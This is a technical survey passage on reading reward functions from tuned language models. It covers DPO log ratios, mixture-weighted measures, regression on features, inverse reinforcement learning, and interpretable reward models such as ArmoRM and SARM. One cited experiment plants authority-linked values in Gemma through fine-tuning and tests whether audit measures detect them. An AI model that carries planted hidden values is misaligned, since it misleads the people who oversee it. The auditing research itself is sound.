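The large negative number for "Sorry" in the first row marks the point where the answer got worse, and that point depends on how the reference model would have continued. Reading the row as token rewards would wrongly suggest that annotators hate the word "Sorry" and don't mind "I can't help with that".

In an example that fits this reading, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one, and calculated token log ratios under their DPO model. The altered words stood out, while the other tokens kept similar log ratios. A false figure makes a summary wrong from that token onwards, so the summary's value should drop there. They present this as qualitative evidence and do not count how often the method works.

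*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) instead treats DPO's token log ratios as estimates of token rewards, assuming that a response's reward is a linear combination of its tokens' rewards. This assumption doesn't determine each token's reward, because it allows potential shaping. The log ratios may still be useful for choosing which tokens to train on.

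### Improbable text and the mixture-weighted log ratio

A log ratio depends only on the proportional change in probability, so it can be very large for text that neither model is likely to produce. If a garbled token's probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸, its log ratio is 9.2. If the probability of answering a question with "Freedom" rises from 10% to 55%, the log ratio is only 1.7, so a ranking by log ratio would put the garbled token far ahead.

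Training also does little to bring the log ratios of improbable responses to the precise values the formula assigns. If the optimum gives a response a probability of one in a billion, a model's log ratio for that response could be off by 10 nats in either direction, and the objective would be at most about 0.0002 × β short of its maximum.

Christian and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared Llama with Gemma. Their remedy is to weight the difference in log-probability by the average of the two probabilities. For a token with probability p under one model and q under the other, the mixture-weighted log ratio is

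½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.55 and the garbled token about 0.00000005.

To test the measure, Christian and colleagues planted a set of values in a model and checked whether the measure would detect them. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 prompt–answer pairs to answer questions about the best thing in the world with ten words linked to authority, such as "obedience", "tradition" and "duty". On nine held-out prompts, the fine-tuned model always answered with one of these words. The researchers then ranked tokens by eight candidate measures, including the raw log ratio and versions that cap very low probabilities.

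With the chat template from training, four of the eight measures put all ten planted words in their top ten: the mixture-weighted log ratio, a version weighted by the altered model's probability alone, a version with log-probabilities capped at −10, and one based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. Without the matching template, the first two tied for first. Christian and colleagues describe the mixture-weighted version in the main text as more sensitive than every alternative, but they report this tie in their appendix. They preferred the mixture-weighted version because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking.

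This was an easy test for a measure that favours probable text, because fine-tuning had made the planted words the model's standard answers. The fine-tuning was also supervised, with no reward or KL penalty, so the test shows that the measure can detect a shift but not whether it can recover a reward.

The weighting has a price, which the four-response example makes visible:

| Response | Reward | Log ratio | Mixture-weighted log ratio |
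|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, direct | 0 | −0.539 | −0.213 |
| B: list, direct | +0.8 | +1.061 | +0.413 |
| C: plain, hedged | −0.4 | −1.339 | −0.211 |
| D: list, hedged | +0.4 | +0.261 | +0.015 |

A and C have almost the same weighted score, although C's reward is 0.4 lower. Adding a list raises the log ratio by 1.6 whether or not the answer hedges, but it raises the weighted score by 0.626 for direct answers and 0.226 for hedged ones. The weighted score shows which changes a user would notice but, unlike the log ratio, cannot be divided into feature weights.

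The weighted score also hides changes in rare but serious answers. If the probability of a dangerous answer rises from one in ten million to one in ten thousand, its log ratio is 6.9 but its weighted score is only 0.0003. A service that handles a million such prompts would still give that answer about 100 times. The score is also unsuitable for full-length responses, because the probability of any exact text several hundred tokens long is so small that every weighted score is practically zero.

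Even single-token scores need careful interpretation. In the comparison of Llama with Gemma, which produced the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love", the third-highest-scoring token was "Un". This is only the start of an answer, perhaps "Unity" or "Understanding", so its score depends on what usually follows it.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses a mask in place of weights. It generates text by favouring tokens with high log ratios, but first discards any token whose probability under the tuned model is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. The log ratios of the remaining tokens are not rescaled. This works for generating text but can mislead an analyst, because the mask removes the tokens that the tuned model has learned to avoid. In the first refusal example, "Sorry" ends up with 1.4% of the probability and "Sure" with 98.6%, so a mask set at one tenth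 would delete "Sorry", the token that changed most.

Christian and colleagues' β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, because they write the optimum as proportional to π_base × exp(β × r) and penalise each nat of divergence by 1/β. Converting their log ratios into rewards therefore requires dividing by β, but their formula for the implicit reward multiplies by it. If the KL coefficient is 0.1, their β is 10, and their formula makes every reward 100 times too large. This error doesn't affect their findings, because the mixture-weighted log ratio doesn't contain β.

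### Any two models define an implicit reward

If two models p and q give a positive probability to the same responses, then for any positive β, q is the exact optimum for the reward β × log(q/p) with p as the reference. This is true however q's developers made it, because putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives p × (q/p), which is q.

Christian and colleagues use this fact to treat Llama as a tuned version of Gemma, though nobody trained it from Gemma. One could do the same with a model and a copy whose parameters had been randomly changed. Rafailov and colleagues similarly conclude that, at the level of single tokens, any language model is optimal for some reward, though perhaps not a well-behaved one. Because an implicit reward can always be calculated, finding one is not evidence that a model learned from a reward or from preferences. To claim more, an analyst has to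 compare the implicit reward with an independent source, such as human choices or a separate reward model.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* compares the implicit reward with scores from an explicit reward model. Its experiments used DPO-tuned versions of two three-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, and varied how strongly generation favoured tokens with high log ratios. As this preference grew stronger, the implicit reward rose steadily. The explicit scores were much higher at moderate strength than in ordinary generation, with hardly any change in response length, but they stayed roughly level over the stronger half of the range. The implicit reward therefore matches the explicit one on broad differences, but a very high implicit reward is weak evidence of a very good response.

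### How well implicit rewards predict preferences

A more direct test is to train an implicit and an explicit reward model on the same comparisons and count how often each ranks unseen pairs correctly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports this test for three instruction-tuned models of two to seven billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time. Across five such settings, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

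The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. An explicit reward model scores the network's final internal vector, whereas an implicit one adds up token log ratios. They trained both kinds from six language models of one to eight billion parameters, using the same data and loss. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%:

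| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did much worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. After training on chat, however, they did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not explain why. Lin and colleagues tested shifts between datasets of chat, instructions and summaries, so their results do not contradict the finding on mathematics and code.

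In the clearest demonstration, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses as chosen and four disagreeing responses as rejected. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy was about 2%. That is far below chance, so training had taught the implicit models to rank paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement.

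This can happen because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. When training raises the probability of a word in the chosen response, it lowers the probability of other words that were likely in the same place, many of which are synonyms. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed internal vectors, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model never exceeds 50% accuracy on tokens it has not seen. The normalising term cancels from the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, so training changes only the output parameters of those two tokens. An explicit reward model can still score an unseen token correctly if the token's internal vector resembles that of a token seen in training.

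Earlier researchers had suggested another explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Their implicit model recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but never produced a correct route. An implicit reward measures relative change, so raising a correct answer's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ adds 4.6 nats, even though the model will still almost never produce it. A high implicit reward therefore does not show that the tuned model will give that response.

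All these tests score rankings, so they provide little evidence about whether the sizes of implicit rewards are right. They also concern models trained directly on comparisons. When a model is tuned by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model, its log ratios can be checked against a known reward, and its errors may be different.

The paraphrase results suggest checking whether a shift persists when the answers are reworded. If the log ratios of hedged answers have fallen, the analyst can replace "may" with "could" and "I think" with "it seems", then score the answers again. If the fall disappears, tuning moved probability away from particular words, and the log ratios are not evidence that the reward penalises hedging.

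## Recovering reward weights from the shift and checking the formula

An implicit reward scores one response at a time. An analyst can find out which features tuning favoured by regressing the shift on features of the responses, much as one regresses annotators' choices on them. The coefficients equal the reward weights divided by β only if the tuned model fits the formula for the optimum, so the analyst must also check whether it does.

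### Regressing log ratios on features

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the formula gives, for two responses to the same prompt,

log ratio(y₁) − log ratio(y₂) = Σ (w_k/β) × [f_k(y₁) − f_k(y₂)]

The prompt constant cancels, so the regression has no intercept. Each coefficient is a feature weight divided by β, in nats.

In the earlier example with four responses, coefficients of 1.6 for a list and −0.8 for a hedge fit every difference in log ratio exactly. For instance, the log ratio of the hedged list (D) is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 above that of the plain, direct answer (A). Multiplying the coefficients by β = 0.5 returns the original weights.

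Real rewards are rarely exact sums of a few named features. If the reward also gives a hedged list a bonus of 0.2, D is 1.2 nats above A instead of 0.8, and no pair of coefficients fits exactly. If the four responses count equally, the best fit is 1.8 for a list and −0.6 for a hedge. If they count in proportion to their reference probabilities, the best fit is 1.69 and −0.72. Both fits are legitimate averages over different mixtures of responses.

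### The reference log-probability as an offset

One can also treat the tuned model's output as a choice. Given that it produces either y₁ or y₂, the probability that it produces y₁ is

σ(log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + Σ (w_k/β) × [f_k(y₁) − f_k(y₂)])

This is a logistic regression with an offset, a term whose coefficient the analyst fixes at one instead of estimating. For the direct list (B) against A, it gives σ(−0.916 + 1.6), or 66%, which matches the tuned probabilities of 0.578 for B and 0.292 for A. Without the offset, the weight on lists would appear to be 0.68 among direct answers and about zero among hedged ones, because hedged lists were already rare before tuning.

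The specification is simply the formula for the optimum, rearranged. A close published relative is contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, which Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use to infer a reward from two models' outputs. For each prompt, they take one response from the tuned model and four from the supervised fine-tuned reference, and train a network to pick out the tuned model's response. The best possible score for this task is the log ratio plus a constant for the prompt. The reference probabilities drop out of the calculation because the reference model's own samples do their work. The method therefore needs only samples, which is useful when a company does not release log-probabilities. (Beigi and colleagues lose a β when they rearrange the formula, so their scores are really rewards divided by β.)

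An analyst who does have log-probabilities can test the offset by freeing its coefficient:

log [π(y₁) / π(y₂)] = a × log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + Σ b_k × [f_k(y₁) − f_k(y₂)]

The plain formula requires a to be 1. The table shows what this regression would return for the four responses under various departures from it. Each response counts as a single token so that temperature acts on whole responses.

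| What happened | a | List | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain formula holds | 1 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| The reward includes a typicality weight of 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| The analyst scored the tuned model at a temperature of 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Training used a reference sharpened by 0.7, but the analyst used the original | 1.43 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| An entropy bonus of the same size replaced the KL penalty | 0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
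| The reward adds 0.2 for a hedged list, and the analyst left this out | 0.42 | 1.07 | −1.20 |

Typicality and a sharpened reference both raise *a* and leave the feature weights unchanged, so an analyst cannot use the regression to distinguish them. A changed temperature rescales everything, but an analyst could detect this only if they knew the true weights.

The last row is the most troublesome because the estimate of a falls to 0.42 when one small term is missing from the reward, even though nothing is wrong with the reference model or the training. The two features alone account for 99% of the variation in the log ratios, so a good fit does not rule out this error. Four responses to one prompt give only three differences, just enough to solve for three coefficients. Data from many prompts would constrain the estimate of a better, but any omitted quality that tends to accompany likely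 text would still bias it.

The relation between likelihood and annotators' preference may also be nonlinear. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. If annotators dislike both gibberish and repetitive text, the true relation rises and then falls, and a single coefficient will depend on which part of the range the responses cover.

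To look for typicality in the form Zhang and colleagues estimated, the analyst should keep the offset at one and add the average log-probability per token as a separate feature. Its coefficient then equals their α divided by β, with no conversion for length.

### Residuals without sampling noise

Unlike an annotator, who may choose differently when shown the same pair twice, a model scoring the same response twice returns the same log-probability, apart from rounding. The residuals in a log-ratio regression are therefore misfit caused by omitted features, curvature, or training that did not reach the optimum.

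Ordinary p-values mean little here because the analyst can easily generate another 10,000 responses, and with enough responses any nonzero coefficient will become significant. Reporting the size of the coefficient and the share of within-prompt variation that the features explain is more informative.

Some uncertainty remains because the coefficients would differ with other prompts or another training seed. The analyst can check the effect of the prompts by resampling whole prompts, but checking the effect of the seed requires retraining.

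Sampling choices from the tuned model adds noise that the analyst can avoid by computing the two log ratios, which give a weight on lists of exactly 1.6. With 1,000 draws that came out as either A or B, the offset regression would estimate the weight as 1.6 with a standard error of 0.067. If the model returns only text, the analyst has to sample.

### Published attempts to infer a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They tuned the models with PPO and a KL term to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then froze the language model and trained a linear layer on its internal vectors to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. The recovered rewards classified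 sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

The method contrasts the tuned model's non-toxic outputs with the untuned model's toxic ones. Because this choice of examples already points towards toxicity, the result does not show that the method would find a reward nobody suspected. However, the result depends to some extent on the tuned model, since accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50% when the original tuning had gone badly.

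Joselowitz and colleagues also tuned models again with the recovered rewards. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of a toxic continuation was 12.4% before tuning, 6.7% after the original tuning and 6.2% after tuning on the recovered reward. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The original tuning had barely changed the larger model, so matching its result is a weak test of the recovered reward.

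Joselowitz and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, which produced 60 versions of the reward. Eight of these classified text about equally well but differed in size, with some mainly penalising toxicity and others mainly rewarding its absence. They regard this variety as a strength because it may reflect the range of human preferences. A simpler explanation is that the loss printed in their paper keeps falling as the gap between toxic and non-toxic scores widens, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops. Differences in log ratio, by contrast, have a fixed size in nats.

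Two related papers address the choice of reward in other ways. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards, narrows it with successive rounds of evidence, and flags prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. The distribution can narrow only where the evidence favours some rewards over others, so it reflects the prior for quantities that the evidence doesn't determine, such as the prompt constants. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) concentrate on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and report more effective retraining than with the standard method. Giving these pairs more influence also changes the mixture of responses that a feature weight averages over.

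Beigi and colleagues tested their method on known rewards. They tuned Llama-2-7B separately against five reward models and compared each recovered reward with the original. Rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The recovered reward agreed with the original on 84% to 88% of pairs. The remaining disagreement could come from errors in the recovered reward or from PPO not reaching the optimum. Computing the log ratios directly would help distinguish these explanations.

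They also trained a new model on each recovered reward. In one comparison, GPT-4 preferred the new model's outputs to those of the original tuned model 48% of the time, which suggests nearly equal quality. The KL divergence between these two models was 0.024, compared with 0.046 between the untuned model and the original tuned model, so by this measure the new model had closed only about half the distance.

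### Utility weights in polite speech

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimate weights that have a meaning from the start. They borrow a model of polite speech that psychologists had fitted to human choices. In a typical scenario, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model sees the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The probability of description u is proportional to

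exp(α × [ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)])

U_inf measures how well the description conveys the true opinion, and U_soc measures how good it makes the listener feel. U_pre measures how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The three ω weights are the shares of the speaker's concern given to each of these, and α sets how strictly the speaker's choices follow the total utility.

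The researchers followed eight training runs, one for each combination of two instruction-tuned models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Qwen kept a higher informational weight than Llama with every dataset and algorithm. For both models, training on UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight than training on HH-RLHF. To check the method, the researchers told commercial models to be informative rather than kind, and the estimated informational weight rose.

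The predictions on held-out data had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random parameter values, which are an easy baseline to beat. Murthy and colleagues also acknowledge that models of this kind suit one type of situation and don't extend easily to open-ended text. Outside multiple choice, the method would need suitable alternative descriptions, which they had trouble getting smaller models to generate.

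The choice rule has no reference term, so the weights describe how a model behaves at each checkpoint and include whatever it learned before tuning. To estimate what tuning added, one would subtract the value of α × ω before tuning from its value after. Suppose the informational share ω stays at 0.4 while α rises from 4 to 6. The product rises from 1.6 to 2.4, so tuning strengthened the preference for informative answers even though the share did not change. The difference is approximate because two of the utilities depend on other fitted parameters.

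### Tests with a known reward

To check the formula, an analyst needs a model whose training reward and β are known. The most direct test is to plot the difference in log ratio against the difference in reward for pairs of responses to the same prompt. The formula predicts a line through the origin with a slope of 1/β. If β is 0.1, each extra 0.1 of reward should add 1 nat to the log ratio.

A high correlation is not enough to confirm the formula, because a model that moved only half as far as predicted could have a perfect correlation and a slope of 5 instead of 10. The log ratio should be the dependent variable in the regression, because the scatter is in the log ratio. If the correlation is 0.7 and the analyst regresses reward on log ratio instead, the slope will suggest a β about half its true value.

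The test can be repeated across runs that share a reward and a reference but differ in β. Multiplying each run's log ratios by its β should give the same differences every time. If those products shrink as β falls, the runs with weak penalties have not reached their optimum. Prompts outside the training set provide a further check. If the points fall on a line for training prompts but not for new ones, the model learned particular answers without learning the reward behind them.

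When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, counting correct answers is enough to check whether a tuned model is near the optimum. The formulas in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) imply that, at the optimum, tuning raises the log-odds of a correct answer by exactly 1/β on every prompt. With β at 0.455, a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time should rise to 50%, and one at 50% should rise to 90%. With β at 0.1, even the 10% prompt should reach 99.96%. If a model tuned at that β still fails one in five such prompts, it is far from the optimum, whatever its average score.

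### Evidence from interpolating between models

Some evidence about runs at several β comes from work with a practical aim. Developers often train many models to find a good β, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, wanted to avoid the cost. If the formula holds, one tuned model is enough to construct all the others:

π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_β(y) / π_ref(y)]^λ

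Setting λ to 5 turns the four-response model tuned at β = 0.5 into the one tuned at β = 0.1. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model.

Normalising this expression over all possible responses is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. They add λ times the tuned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's and sample from the result. This is an approximation. In the earlier refusal example, where "Sorry" always leads to a refusal, doubling β from 0.5 to 1 should give "Sorry" a probability of 7.8%, but the token-by-token version gives 7.1%. They differ because the value of opening with "Sure" is an average weighted towards the better endings, and the weighting depends on β.

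In experiments on summarisation, reducing false statements and dialogue, Liu and colleagues report that an interpolated model behaves very similarly to one retrained at the corresponding β. This supports the prediction that log ratios grow in proportion to 1/β, at least well enough to reproduce overall behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the log ratios match the reward, because two runs could deviate from the reward in the same way and still interpolate well. Models could also behave similarly overall despite large errors on individual responses.

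Extrapolation makes such errors visible. At λ = 10, a dialogue model still refused to explain how to make a fake credit card, but its text began to lose coherence. At that setting, an error of 0.3 nats in a log ratio becomes 3 nats, which multiplies the odds of a badly chosen token by about 20.

The method doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to imitate the interpolated distribution. Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the two networks' parameters, which took less time and memory but performed worse. The formula predicts probabilities and doesn't imply that averaging parameters would work.

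### When training misses the optimum

**Early stopping.** If a run ends early, the log ratios fall short of their final values, and not necessarily by the same proportion. A weight fitted to such a run measures how far behaviour had moved when training stopped. For example, suppose we run plain gradient ascent on the four responses, with one adjustable logit for each. At first, each logit moves in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average of 0.08. D's reward is well above average, but its probability is only 5%, so its logit hardly moves. After one small step, the regression gives lists 1.54 times the weight of hedges in absolute size, when the true ratio is 2. Murthy and colleagues found that weights change most in the first quarter of training, but the concern remains because rare responses may still be changing after the common ones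 have settled.

**Limited model families.** A network may be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where the nine correct sequences are those whose first and last tokens match. His model predicts the last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot check the first. It can easily produce the three sequences that repeat a single token, by copying the middle token. With β at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on those three, and with β at 0.1 it put 97% on just one.

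All nine correct sequences earn the same reward, so the formula gives them equal log ratios. A regression on the trained model would instead give a strong weight to repeating a token, which is not a feature of the reward. That weight reflects both what the reward favours and what the model can easily do. A richer model would not fully solve the problem, since Dymetman found that gradient ascent could still collapse at small β even when the model could represent the target.

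The training method also affects the result. Fan shows that supervised fine-tuning on examples weighted by exp(r/β) aims at the same optimum but minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. With a network of unlimited capacity, the two methods would agree. In Dymetman's example, fitting the ideal distribution of correct sequences this way gave a model that was correct 39% of the time, barely above the original 35%, but kept much more variety. Two developers with the same reward, reference and β could therefore publish models with different fitted weights.

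DPO's implicit rewards can also grow without bound. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) traces this to pairs that annotators judged only once. The observed preference rate for such a pair is 100%, which the Bradley–Terry model can match only with an infinite reward gap. The DPO loss is only 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it keeps falling as the gap grows. Changing β affects how fast the gap grows but doesn't stop it. The paper's proof assumes that every response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. Real networks share parameters across responses, which limits the growth somewhat, but Fisch and colleagues argue that models with billions of parameters come close to the assumption.

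The sign of a weight fitted to a DPO model, and perhaps its size relative to other weights, can still be informative about the training pairs. Its absolute size depends partly on how long training ran, so multiplying by β does not give a reward in units of annotators' disagreement. Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to train an explicit reward model first and then minimise, for pairs of responses,

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β × [log ratio(y₁) − log ratio(y₂)])²

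They prove that, with sufficiently diverse responses, minimising this loss gives the same solution as the usual KL-regularised objective. The loss also applies the straight-line test during training, so the loss that remains on new pairs measures the departure from the formula. In their experiments, training against a family of plausible reward models performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

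Fisch and colleagues mention a method that updates the reference model during training. The shifts from successive stages add up. If two stages use the same reward and β and each reaches its optimum, an analyst who multiplies the shift from the original reference by β will report weights twice their true size, though the ratio between the weights will be correct. An analyst who has the intermediate reference models could fit each stage separately.

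The formula doesn't apply to training without a KL penalty, because there is no β. Dymetman cites 2025 work that drops the penalty when training on long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that it is unnecessarily conservative. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, every way of dividing probability among the correct answers gives the same expected reward, from copying the reference model's proportions to always giving the same answer. The division that training produces depends on the starting point, the algorithm and chance. An analyst can still compute log ratios and regress them on features, and the coefficients will accurately summarise how the model's habits changed. But tuning can make lists more common among correct answers even if the reward doesn't favour them.

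## Reading weights and activations inside the networks

Analysts can read a regression coefficient because the prediction is a weighted sum, every input has a name, and they know the units of each input. Few of the billions of numbers inside a network meet even the first condition. The weights in a reward model's last layer, often called the value head, do meet it. This layer takes the network's final internal vector, whose entries are called activations, and computes

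r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

In reward models built on Llama 3 8B, d is 4,096, and none of the activations comes with a name.

### Rotating the activations

Suppose the final vector had only two coordinates, with h₁ equal to 1 for a list and h₂ equal to 1 for a hedge. The weights are +0.8 and −0.4, as in the earlier example with four responses. Now rotate the coordinates:

u₁ = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and u₂ = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂

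The weights that give the same scores are now +0.16 and −0.88:

| Response | Original activations | Rotated activations | Score, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, direct | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B: list, direct | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) | +0.8 |
| C: plain, hedged | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.4 |
| D: list, hedged | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) | +0.4 |

The earlier layers can compensate for the rotation, so two networks can score every text identically and still have different weights in the last layer. Another rotation gives weights of 0.89 and zero, so even the number of large weights depends on the rotation.

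Adding a list moves the activations by (1, 0) in the original coordinates and by (0.6, −0.8) in the rotated ones, and the score rises by 0.8 in both. An analyst can therefore interpret how the score changes along a direction that someone has linked to a feature, but not the weight on a single coordinate.

### Named ratings in ArmoRM

One way to get named inputs is to make the network predict ratings that people have already defined. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model called ArmoRM this way in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an existing Llama-3 8B reward model and trained a linear layer on its final vector to predict 19 ratings from public datasets, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and code readability. They rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1.

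A small gating network then takes the prompt, but not the response, and produces 19 non-negative mixing weights that sum to one. It can give safety a large weight on a dangerous request and a small one on a maths problem. The weights are the same for every response to a prompt, so for any one prompt ArmoRM's score is a fixed weighted sum of named ratings.

Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each rating. They choose the multiple so that the corrected rating has no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback dataset. The corrected rating could still correlate with verbosity among responses to the same prompt, a fault that Lamparth and colleagues found in another length correction.

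The documentation page for the released model, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, lists the three coefficients largest in magnitude for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". They are +0.199 on code complexity, −0.109 on verbosity and +0.079 on following instructions. The gating network cannot produce a negative weight, so the negative coefficient on verbosity comes from the verbosity correction.

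The largest coefficient is on code complexity, although the prompt has nothing to do with code. ArmoRM learned to predict this rating from programming answers, so its score for a list of synonyms is an extrapolation, and the rating's name is a poor guide to what raises that score.

The coefficients are also hard to interpret without their units. One point on the original five-point verbosity scale equals 0.2 on ArmoRM's scale, so an extra point lowers the score by 0.022. During training, Wang and colleagues multiplied the score by an adjustable factor, initially 100, and then converted the result to a preference probability. If the factor stayed near 100, an extra point of verbosity would lower the log-odds by about 2.2, which is a large effect even though the coefficient looks small.

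ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its frozen network. Using named ratings therefore did not reduce accuracy, although ArmoRM also learned from rating data, which may explain some of the gain.

### A sparse autoencoder before the value head

Each ArmoRM rating is itself a weighted sum of 4,096 unnamed activations. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, try to name the inputs to the value head instead. Their design, SARM, has three stages:

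1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, using the last token of each sentence in ordinary web text. For the 8B model it has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.
2. Discard the later layers and attach a value head to the autoencoder's features, so that the score is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight.
3. Train the value head and the remaining Llama layers on about 80,000 comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, keeping the autoencoder's encoder frozen.

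After training, GPT-4o described each feature from texts that activated it:

| GPT-4o's description | Weight | One text that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | A chemistry calculation that ends in a boxed answer |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | An offer to answer any other questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 | A joke about nationalities in a bar |
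| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | Instructions to delete evidence of hacking |

The signs of the weights are plausible, but some of the descriptions are imprecise. For example, an offer of further help is not an ethical consideration, yet GPT-4o reported no clear exceptions to the description that calls it one. Unlike WIMHF, SARM does not test each description on further examples.

The autoencoder learned to describe Llama's original activations, but training the Llama layers beneath the frozen encoder changes those activations. The layers could learn to activate the "calculations" feature for good answers of many kinds, and that feature's weight would then measure general quality. Zhang and colleagues waited until after this training to name the features, which helps, but they don't report whether the autoencoder still reconstructs the new activations.

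A comparison in the SARM paper makes the concern more serious. The 4-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of Skywork's 8B model at 71.8. Replacing SARM's pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score only to 68.4. The pretrained features improve accuracy, but training can evidently produce a fairly good reward model from features that started with no meaning.

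Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could change the reward model's preferences by multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, while those for all other responses barely moved as a group. Changing one weight can only affect responses in which that feature is active, so the experiment mainly tests where the feature is active. The comparison group combined bad responses to safety prompts with all responses to other prompts, so a rise among the bad responses could be hard to see.

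### Scale, frequency and differences within a prompt

A SARM weight of +0.0008 can't be interpreted without knowing the size of the activation it multiplies. If a feature's activations were ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, the scores would be identical. The autoencoder's training sets the scale by a convention unrelated to how noticeable the feature is to a reader.

Here are three invented features, each with a constant activation when it is active:

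| Feature | Weight | Activation | Contribution when active | Share of responses | Standard deviation of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | +0.0008 | 100 | +0.08 | 20% | 0.032 |
| Polite closing | +0.0002 | 1,000 | +0.20 | 50% | 0.100 |
| Harmful advice | −0.0009 | 2,000 | −1.80 | 0.1% | 0.057 |

Calculations have four times the weight of polite closings but contribute less than half as much to a response's score. Harmful advice has by far the largest effect when it occurs, but polite closings account for more of the variation in scores because they are common. An analyst should report contribution and frequency along with weight.

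Even these figures can be misleading if the feature is active in every response to a prompt, as a feature for calculations might be in answers to a maths problem, because its contribution then largely cancels when annotators compare two responses. The average difference in contribution between two responses to the same prompt is therefore more informative than the contribution itself.

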